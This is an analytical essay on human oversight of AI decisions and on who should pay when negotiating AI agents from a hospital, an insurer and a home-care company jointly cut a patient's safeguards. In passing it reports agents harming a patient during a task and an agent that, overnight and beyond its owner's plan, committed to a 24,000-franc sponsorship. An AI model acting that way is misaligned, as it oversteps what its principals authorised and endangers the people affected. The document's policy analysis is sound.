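In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This would help businesses that automate routine contracts, but it would not resolve whether an agent's offer counts as a decision or remove the separate conditions for health data.

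### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Experiments show that people often accept wrong advice from a machine, a tendency known as automation bias. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
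|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the experts misread most of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. These radiologists could see the complete image, whereas the home-infusion physician saw much less of the plan.

Explaining an AI's advice to human reviewers may not be enough to help them catch its errors. In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute breathing failure. They were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce that drop.

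Reporting on one insurer suggests that doctors may hardly look at some cases once a computer has sorted them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process applied to claims for treatment patients had already received, so the figure is poor evidence about prior authorization.

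Employers can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said it used the tool as a guide, not to make coverage decisions. If STAT's account is right, those employees could formally depart from the prediction but had little freedom to do so in practice.

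Mello and colleagues cite a study which found that Medicare Advantage plans overturned nearly 82% of the denials that patients or providers appealed. This suggests that the first review misses many errors. But few people appeal, those who do probably have stronger cases, and they may send documents that the first reviewer never had.

Data on AI agents partly supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Many of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not show that people failed to check. In February the company had reported that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem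 to have switched from approving each step to supervising the agent generally, which works for software that a programmer can test and repair. It is less suitable for a discharge plan, because a mistake may go unnoticed until the patient gets sick.

Human review can still improve results. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. But the combination tended to do better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. A physician probably judges the medical safety of a discharge plan better than an agent built to bargain over its terms, so the physician's approval is worth having if the physician gets a real chance to use that judgment.

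What a reviewer sees first also matters. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that designs that made people think before accepting the AI's advice, for example by deciding for themselves first, reduced overreliance, though participants liked those designs least. Mello and colleagues similarly recommend that insurers have a medical professional assess complex requests without seeing the AI's summary of the file or its recommendation to deny, because the summary can give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer.

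In the home-infusion case, the physician would decide from the patient's record which safeguards were necessary before seeing what the agents had agreed. A physician who had just written down "second blood test" would be much more likely to notice that it was missing from the agreement.

### The physician as a moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame instead protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

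One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to take over. They misunderstood what was happening and stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes. Elish accepts that they made mistakes but argues that years of automation had given pilots less practice at flying by hand, and that they then had to do so without warning in the hardest conditions.

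The home-infusion physician partly fits this description. The hospital chose the agent, the agent reduced the plan to one line, and the physician had no say in the insurer's limits or the home-care company's staffing. But the physician could have asked to see the full plan and did not. Some blame is fair, especially if the hospital allowed enough time and the physician could open the record with one click. Blame would be much less fair if the physician had 60 such summaries to approve that afternoon and the hospital complained about anyone who fell behind.

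Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, interviewed 40 clinicians, administrators and AI developers in one British hospital group. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for what happened to patients while relying on AI whose workings they could not see. The study records opinions from a single organisation, so it does not show who actually takes the blame after an injury.

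The hospital would usually have to pay for its employee's negligence, so the doctor might lose little money but could still face a disciplinary case or a damaged career. The approval could also benefit companies that had more control. The insurer, the home-care company and the agents' makers could all argue that the doctor took responsibility for the plan by approving it. Courts should give that argument weight only to the extent that the doctor could see the cuts, had time to consider them and could have stopped the plan. Otherwise, a company could reduce its liability by arranging for someone else to approve the plan.

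### Who should approve the combined plan?

Approval in the home-infusion case could realistically work in three ways. The hospital's physician could approve for everyone, each side's clinicians could approve separately, or the owners could give one named person the whole plan and the authority to stop it.

| Design | Information needed | Time needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's physician alone | The patient's record, the original request and the agreed plan | Enough to read all three | Refuse the plan and keep the patient in hospital |
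| A clinician for each owner | The same, shared among all of them | Enough to read it and talk to one another | Reverse their own side's cut and block the plan |
| One named person | The same, plus each owner's reasons for its cuts | Enough to read it and question the owners | Block the plan and keep current care in place, with the insurer paying meanwhile |

Approval by the hospital's physician is the easiest to introduce because it needs no agreement with the other owners. Both Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the FDA's guidance on independent review point towards giving this physician a proper display. But the physician can refuse a six-day stay without being able to make the insurer pay for ten days, and a hospital that bears the cost of every refusal may soon pressure its doctors to refuse less often.

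If each owner's clinician must approve the plan, the process includes someone with power over each cut. An insurer's doctor who learned that the blood test had been cut might restore two hospital days. But each clinician may assume that another has checked the whole plan, so three approvals could look more reassuring than one without involving any more thought. Srinivasan and colleagues found this kind of diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents, and people are prone to it too.

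Naming a single person avoids that problem, because that person can't expect anyone else to do the check. Like the safety lead in the sepsis experiment, this person would need a written standard and the right to suspend the plan. The standard here would be a list of safeguards the patient must keep. The treating physician is the natural choice, but the insurer might object that a hospital employee would always choose the longer stay. The owners could answer this by letting the insurer challenge the decision afterwards and recover the cost if an independent doctor found the extra days plainly unnecessary.

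This design could also turn the named person into a moral crumple zone, blamed for harm they had little power to prevent, because their name would be on every plan. The owners should therefore record what that person saw, how long they had and whether anyone overruled them. Naming someone should not relieve the owners of their duties, such as setting sensible limits for their agents.

All three designs cause delay. Under federal rules, many American health plans have up to 72 hours to answer urgent prior authorization requests and seven days to answer non-urgent ones. If a day in hospital costs €1,000, a one-day wait for approval breaks even if the approval prevents one €300,000 loss in every 300 cases. With a three-day wait, it would have to prevent one in every 100. These calculations leave out the risk of catching another infection in hospital and the needs of the next patient waiting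 for the bed.

Staff time is also limited. Healthcare Brew cites a 2024 survey in which American physicians and their staff spent an average of 13 hours a week on prior authorization. If they had to examine every negotiated plan closely, they would probably start approving plans by habit. The named person could therefore review only plans that lost more than one requested safeguard in negotiation, the same limit the hospital could have set for its own agent. The rest could go through with a light check.

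## Which ways of allocating liability have been proposed, and how do they perform?

Lawyers, regulators and AI researchers have proposed many ways to decide who pays when AI agents cause harm. Most of them were thinking of a single agent or a team working on one task, so their schemes need adapting to fit three owners who bargained against one another. In the home-infusion case, the patient would receive anything from nothing to the full €300,000, depending on the scheme.

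### Five tests and two sets of facts

IMDA's working group generally agreed that a liability rule should hold people to account, compensate victims and deter harmful conduct without holding back innovation too much. Those aims suggest five tests:

- Payment: does the patient receive the full €300,000, even if one owner is insolvent?
- Prevention: do the parties able to prevent the harm have a good reason to do so?
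- Proof: can the patient prove the necessary facts at a reasonable cost?
- Fairness: does the scheme treat a careful party better than a careless one?
- Fit: does the scheme match duties the parties already have?

Much depends on whether anyone was careless, so each scheme must handle two cases. In the careless case, a court finds that the insurer took reasonable care but the hospital and the home-care company did not. In the careful case, all three owners took reasonable care, but nobody caught the returning infection in time. Both cases follow Version A, in which restoring any one of the three safeguards would have saved the patient.

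Ordinary negligence law is the benchmark. In the careless case, if the hospital and the home-care company are equally at fault and jointly liable, each ends up paying €150,000. In the careful case, the patient gets nothing.

### Each owner answers for its own agent

British regulators have taken the simplest approach, applying existing law to whoever uses the agent. Four regulators, for competition, financial services, data protection and communications, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), their joint statement of 30 October, outlines how existing law and regulation apply to personal AI agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) also wrote to ministers about what the regulators expect of firms that sell these agents.

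When Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain, the competition regulator, the CMA (2026), said that consumer protection law applies to such agents as it does to any other product. In the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, Karen Croxson of the CMA says that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do.

This stops a business from blaming its software but does not settle how three businesses should divide one loss. The patient would still need a legal claim against at least one of them, so the payments would be the same as under the benchmark.

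A stronger version would copy vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employers were careful. In 2019 the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended a similar rule in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. Under this rule, an organisation that used an autonomous system in place of a human helper would be liable for the system on the same terms as for the human.

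A court would then ask whether a person who negotiated the way the hospital's agent did would have been careless. The patient could use the agent's messages to show what it did, without having to find out how the hospital had chosen, tested or instructed it.

Under the older law, an employer is generally not liable when an employee goes off on a "frolic", doing something unconnected with the job. Yao applies this idea to agents that drift from their task, and also discusses a less clear-cut case. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao asks whether a payment like that was part of the plan Heyneman shared with the agent or only a route the agent had chosen. In the home-infusion case, the agents did what their owners had sent them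 to do, so none of the owners could argue that their agent had gone off on a frolic.

A principal's liability also often depends on how much control it had. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) repeats a warning that operators could then avoid liability by failing to control their agents. The rule would work better if liability depended on using the agent, however loosely the principal supervised it.

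In the careless case, the hospital and the home-care company would again pay €150,000 each, because a careful human negotiator would have consulted a clinician before accepting that plan. In the careful case, the patient would still get nothing, because vicarious liability requires a wrongful act and each agent behaved as a competent person would have.

A supporter could reply that every agent accepted the combined plan, so a court can judge that acceptance as well as the separate cuts. This is a good answer if the plan looked dangerous when the agents accepted it, but not if the danger became clear only afterwards.

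The rule could also hurt consumers. If the patient's own agent had joined the talks and accepted the plan, the other owners might argue that the patient had agreed to the risk. Lawmakers could prevent this by providing that a consumer's agent cannot accept a risk of injury on the consumer's behalf.

### Presuming that the side that started it is liable

Srinivasan offers legislators three options for harm caused by agents from several developers: joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible.

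This makes sense for delegation, because the developer can restrict which other agents the orchestrator uses and make it keep records. But in a negotiation, no agent directs the others. The nearest equivalent is the side that opened the talks, which here was the hospital. Under Srinivasan's wording, the maker of the hospital's agent would owe the €300,000. If the presumption applied to owners instead, the hospital would owe it.

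The patient could easily prove who sent the first message. In the careful case, the hospital would pay nothing if proving that it took reasonable care counted as a rebuttal. If it instead had to prove that its conduct did not contribute to the harm, it would pay everything, because the missing blood test was necessary to the harm.

Which agent spoke first is a poor indicator of who could have prevented an injury. If liability fell on the owner whose agent spoke first, the insurer would have been liable for the same plan had its agent opened by asking for a discharge date. Owners would soon tell their agents to wait for the other side to start.

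Legislators could define the initiating party by its role instead of by the order of messages, as the party that needs the combined result and brings in the others to achieve it. For a treatment plan, that would be the hospital, no matter whose agent wrote first. But the rule would then rest on the hospital's responsibility for the patient, and it would be simpler to write the rule in those terms.

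### Making the best-placed party pay

Kolt suggests allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. Evidence of these would include access to information such as safety test results, the power to change how an agent works, and technical and financial resources. Kolt considers this more practical than looking for the most culpable party, because the people who design and operate agents can blame the harm on the agents' autonomy.

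The hospital had the patient's records and employed doctors who could read the plan. Under the invented costs used earlier to measure blame, its safeguard was also the cheapest to maintain. Legal economists, following Guido Calabresi, call such a party the cheapest cost avoider. A rule that places liability on that party would make the hospital pay most or all of the €300,000, in both the careful and the careless case.

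The maker of the hospital's agent might share the cost, since it could have added a clinician check for all its customers at once. If the agents had met on a platform, its operator might be liable too. *Operational Agency* argues that letting agents interact without restriction or moderation is a decision about safety, which courts can assess as they would a developer's decision to leave out content filters.

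The two parts of Kolt's test, resources and the ability to prevent harm, can point to different parties. The insurer may be much richer than the hospital, but it had less information about the patient. Kolt does not give a formula for weighing the two, so a court that cared mostly about resources could make the insurer pay €300,000 despite finding that it had been careful.

The uncertainty is a serious drawback because nobody can buy the right amount of insurance or take the right precautions without knowing who will be liable. Legislators could reduce it by naming the responsible party for each type of transaction, such as the treating hospital for treatment plans. They could consider the parties' financial resources only when deciding who must carry insurance.

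Kolt also warns that holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care could discourage the best-resourced developers from making them. Hospitals might then have to choose between specialised agents from companies with fewer resources and general office agents. One answer is to apply the higher standard to the task, whichever kind of agent performs it. A hospital that used a general agent to negotiate treatment would then have to meet the standard for treatment planning, so it would have no legal reason to prefer the less suitable product.

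### Paying the patient first and arguing later

IMDA's group considered strict liability for a defined set of parties, such as the model developer, the company that built the agent and the deployer. A claimant could sue any of them. They would then divide the loss among themselves through contribution claims, based partly on how much control each had.

Disputes over technical evidence could prolong those claims, so the group also discussed having one designated party pay first. The law could choose that party for its financial strength or its closeness to the events. The group accepted that choosing both the set of parties and the first payer would be complicated.

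Its example involved one agent's supply chain, but the idea extends easily to three owners. Suppose the hospital pays first, because it is closest to the patient. The table shows what each owner ends up paying.

| Situation | Hospital | Insurer | Home-care company | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless case | €150,000 | €0 | €150,000 | €300,000 |
| Careless case, home-care company insolvent and uninsured | €300,000 | €0 | €0 | €300,000 |
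| Careful case, contribution only from parties at fault | €300,000 | €0 | €0 | €300,000 |
| Careful case, equal shares if nobody was at fault | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €300,000 |

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already requires the insurer of a self-driving car to compensate people injured when the car was driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to find out whether the software or a sensor failed.

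Paying first would burden the hospital, which would have to lend money to its bargaining partners and might never get it back. But the hospital is better placed than the patient to guard against an insolvent partner. The insurer could pay first instead, since it has money and already employs people to handle claims. But the patient would then have to seek compensation from the organisation that refused to pay for four days in hospital.

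### Firms that form a single unit

In its 2019 report, the European expert group proposed a rule for firms that cooperate, under a contract or something similar, to provide different elements of a "commercial and technological unit". If a victim can show that at least one element caused the damage in a way that creates liability, but not which one, all the firms would be jointly and severally liable.

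Three factors help to decide whether a unit exists:

- how far the firms marketed the elements together
- how much the elements depend on one another technically
- how specific or exclusive the combination is

The group's example was a smart alarm. One company makes the alarm, another makes the smart-home system it connects to, a third installs the system, and a fourth runs the underlying software platform. The companies have detailed contracts about how their products work together. When a burglar breaks in, the alarm fails to alert the police, and nobody can establish why. The homeowner should be able to sue all four companies together.

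This closely resembles Version C of the home-infusion case, in which one of the agents miscopied the number of nurse checks. If the three owners formed a unit, and the owner of an agent that miscopied a number was liable for it, the patient could collect €300,000 from any one of them. Without evidence about which agent was at fault, each owner would probably end up paying €100,000. But in the careless and careful cases, everyone knows who made each cut, so the rule would add nothing.

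The owners also probably do not form a unit. Their agents depended on one another to reach a plan, but the owners did not market a product together, and a hospital deals with many insurers and home-care companies. The three might count as a unit if they ran a home-treatment programme under a shared brand, with their agents built to work together.

Joint liability seems harsh on the two owners whose agents copied the number correctly. The expert group's approach is still defensible for a real unit, because its members chose one another and can agree to keep logs that would identify the mistake. It would be much harder to defend if the definition of a unit were widened to include organisations that only met to bargain.

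### Paying according to causal contribution

Each owner could instead pay in proportion to how much its agent contributed to the harm, regardless of fault. If contribution is measured by the Shapley value, each owner pays €100,000 in both cases, because all three cuts were necessary for the harm. The careful insurer pays as much as the careless hospital. If the home-care company is insolvent and each owner owes only its own share, the patient receives €200,000.

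The scheme is also expensive to run, because the patient would have to pay experts to defend figures like the points in Version D against three opponents with good reason to dispute them.

Assigning part of the responsibility to the software creates another problem. An agent has no money, so if a jury assigned 40% to the three agents and the law did not pass that share on to their owners, the patient would lose €120,000.

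Causal shares are more useful once the patient has been compensated, because the owners can afford experts and the patient does not have to wait for the result.

### Strict liability with limits

Members of IMDA's group disagreed about strict liability for agents. Supporters wanted to spare victims from tracing fault through opaque systems, while opponents feared that open-ended claims would keep firms out of the market. The group identified several compromises: capping liability, limiting it to parties within one or two "hops" of the harm, or restricting the rule to high-risk uses or to dealings between businesses and consumers.

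A cap on liability reduces the patient's compensation only if it is lower than the patient's loss. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. That limit would cover the patient's €300,000 loss, whereas a limit of €200,000 would leave €100,000 unpaid.

Limits based on distance are harder to apply, because IMDA's paper does not define a hop. The hospital and the home-care company looked after the patient directly, so they could count as one hop away. The insurer's refusal reached the patient through the hospital, which could make it two. A one-hop limit would then leave the hospital and the home-care company paying €150,000 each. A two-hop limit would add the insurer and, leaving the makers aside, reduce each share to €100,000. But the insurer also had a policy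 with the patient, which arguably puts it one hop away. The parties could easily end up arguing about how to count hops instead of who was at fault.

Some members also worried that strict liability would treat firms that invested in safety the same as those that did not, and so discourage careful development. Others replied that firms know agents are unpredictable when they use them, so taking care should not excuse the firms.

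The worry that hospitals have no reason to be careful if care is no defence in court is only partly justified, because care still reduces the number of claims. Suppose one negotiated plan in every 1,000 causes a €300,000 loss, an average of €300 per plan. If a clinician's check costs €50 per plan and prevents all these losses, a hospital that would otherwise have to pay for them saves €250 per plan.

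Sharing the liability weakens this incentive. If the hospital pays only a third of each loss, the same check saves it €100 per plan in compensation. The hospital would still introduce the check if it cost €50, but not if it cost €150, even though the check would prevent €300 in losses. Dividing the loss according to fault can correct this, because a hospital that skipped a reasonable check could have to pay for the whole loss.

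The group also discussed *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case about water that burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. The ruling made landowners strictly liable for dangerous things that escape from their land. Some members saw a similarity with agents that behave unexpectedly, while others hesitated to call agents dangerous. The analogy does not fit the home-infusion case, because the agents followed their instructions and nothing escaped from anyone's control.

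### Compulsory insurance

*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends insurance for markets where agents deal with one another, partly because responsibility for collective decisions is hard to establish. Insurance would compensate victims and could also restrict which agents take part, since insurers could refuse to cover agents without adequate controls. Insurers could also adjust premiums to the risk of each agent's approved role and tasks.

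Ordinary liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, so it would not help the patient in the careful case. Its main benefit is that it covers the policyholder's share when the policyholder is insolvent. If the home-care company went bankrupt in the careless case, its insurer would pay the company's €150,000, so the hospital would not have to.

In 2026 the insurance market moved in the opposite direction. In August, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders had not checked their cover.

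Other policies do not mention AI, which is not much safer for the policyholder. Conventional policies were never designed for AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). A think-tank report found that the market was split and had no clear standard, so silence about AI could lead to disputes over claims (covered in Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

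Specialist cover exists but is not yet common. Erin Kenneally says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies and that insurers are excluding AI from their policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company aims to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has an interest in drawing attention to this gap in cover. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), a San Francisco start-up called Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and back the remaining risk with its own money.

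A monitor that watches only one owner's agent could still miss the danger in the home-infusion case. Each cut might look acceptable by itself, so the monitor would have to examine the whole plan before the agent accepted it.

Broad exclusions would also make coverage harder to settle after an injury. Suppose the home-care company's policy excludes any loss "arising out of" AI. Its insurer could argue that the exclusion applies because an agent negotiated the single daily check, while the company could argue that the loss arose from too little nursing. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad one could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

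A law that required insurance but allowed these exclusions would achieve very little. Legislators would have to prohibit insurers from using an AI exclusion to avoid compensating an injured person. Insurers might respond that one faulty model update could injure patients at thousands of hospitals at once, which is much harder to insure than unrelated accidents. A government could cover losses above a certain total, as the United States does for terrorism insurance.

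### A no-fault fund

A fund could pay the patient even when every owner had been careful. Suppose agents negotiate 100,000 treatment plans a year and ten of them each lead to a €300,000 loss. A levy of €30 per plan would cover the €3 million in losses, not counting running costs. If the three owners split the levy equally, each would pay €10 per plan, and none would face a sudden bill for €300,000.

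New Zealand has run a national no-fault accident scheme since 1974, and it covers injuries caused by medical treatment. It replaces up to 80% of lost earnings but does not generally pay for pain and suffering. In return, people whose injuries it covers usually cannot sue for compensation.

The scheme defines treatment broadly enough to help in a case like this, since it includes decisions not to provide treatment. But it excludes injuries caused solely by decisions about allocating resources. A fund that copied this exclusion might reject a patient harmed only by the insurer's refusal to pay for hospital days, while accepting one harmed by the missing blood test. The home-infusion patient would have a good argument that the allocation of resources was not the sole cause, but a fund for negotiated plans would do better to omit the exclusion.

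The patient would still have to show that the negotiated cuts caused the harm, since some infections return whatever the hospital does. That would be much easier than proving who was careless.

A flat levy gives owners little reason to prevent injuries, which is the most serious objection to it. A hospital that added a €50 check would pay the same €10 levy. The fund could charge more to owners whose plans often led to claims, and could recover compensation it had paid from careless owners. Both measures would require the fund to investigate injuries, which would use up some of the savings from avoiding court.

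### Treating the agents as one legal person

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter. In 2019 the Commission's own expert group concluded that legal personality was unnecessary for liability purposes, because the harm such systems cause can generally be attributed to existing people or organisations.

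*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a related idea for groups, making a collective of agents liable as a firm is. The patient would not have to work out each agent's contribution, but a collective can pay only what it owns. If each owner had put €20,000 into the group, the patient would receive €60,000 in either case, assuming the group was liable. The owners could refuse to pay more, as shareholders can when a company goes bankrupt. In the careless case, the patient would be worse off than under negligence law.

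Legislators could require the collective to carry enough insurance, which would be a compulsory insurance scheme, or make its owners pay any shortfall, which would be a form of joint liability. Either way, the new legal person adds little except paperwork. The group of agents in the home-infusion case also existed for only one negotiation, so someone would have to register and fund a separate entity for every treatment plan.

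The idea is more promising for a permanent arrangement. If the owners set up a company to run a platform where their agents negotiate treatment plans, that company could hold insurance, keep the logs and check each finished plan. Because it would be an ordinary company, the law would not have to treat the agents themselves as a legal person.

### Combining the schemes

Many of these schemes answer different questions, so legislators need not choose only one. Some determine how the patient gets paid, and others determine who finally bears the cost. One combination would work like this:

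1. The hospital pays the patient €300,000 once the patient shows that cuts the agents negotiated caused the injury. The patient does not have to prove fault.
2. The hospital recovers money from any other owner at fault, in shares that reflect fault and causal contribution.
3. If nobody was at fault, the three owners pay equal shares.
4. Every owner carries insurance that covers its agent's negotiations, with no AI exclusion that applies to injured people.

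In the careless case, the hospital and the home-care company would each end up paying €150,000. If the home-care company were insolvent, its insurer would pay its share. In the careful case, each of the three owners would pay €100,000. For the second step to work, the owners would need compatible logs and an agreement on who investigates complaints, like the one that makers of connected insulin devices need.

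The insurer could object to paying €100,000 in the careful case, because it did nothing wrong and may owe the patient no duty of care. But it would have saved money from shorter stays and automated bargaining. IMDA's group suggested that, when agents cause harm despite everyone's precautions, lawmakers might consider whether each party's share of the risk reflects its share of the benefits. By that standard, making the patient bear the whole loss is harder to justify. If the insurer gained much less than the others, the law could give it a smaller share of the loss.

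A stronger objection is that the rule might discourage the use of agents even where they are safer than people. A hospital whose staff negotiated by telephone would pay only for harm caused by negligence, while one that used agents would also pay for harm caused by careful decisions. Legislators could avoid this bias by applying the rule to people as well as agents whenever an organisation negotiates away a safeguard that a clinician had requested, but that would be a much larger change to medical law.

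The owners may prefer to settle their shares of liability by contract before any negotiation starts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that examines how English law applies to new technology, has left open how such a contract would interact with the ordinary rules on negligence, agency and vicarious liability when several agents are involved. A statute could provide that the contract sets the owners' shares but never reduces what the patient can claim.

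A government that did not want to make careful owners pay €100,000 each could instead keep negligence law for when an owner was careless and use a no-fault fund for when none was. The patient might then have to go through a negligence case before finding out whether to apply to the fund. Letting the fund pay at once and then sue any careless owner would solve that problem.

### How the schemes compare

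The ratings below are for the home-infusion case and reflect both the careless and the careful facts. "Mixed" means a scheme does well on only one set of facts, or only with extra conditions.

| Scheme | Payment | Prevention | Proof | Fairness | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each owner answers for its agent's wrongs | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Good |
| Initiating side presumed liable | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Poor | Mixed |
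| Best-placed party pays | Good | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Good |
| Hospital pays first, then recovers from those at fault | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Mixed |
| Joint liability of a commercial and technological unit | Poor | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Poor |
| Shares by causal contribution | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Mixed |
| Strict liability with limits | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Mixed | Mixed |
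| Negligence with compulsory insurance | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Good | Good |
| No-fault fund with a flat levy | Good | Poor | Good | Mixed | Mixed |
| Agents' collective as a legal person | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Mixed | Poor |
| Combined scheme in four steps | Good | Good | Good | Mixed | Mixed |
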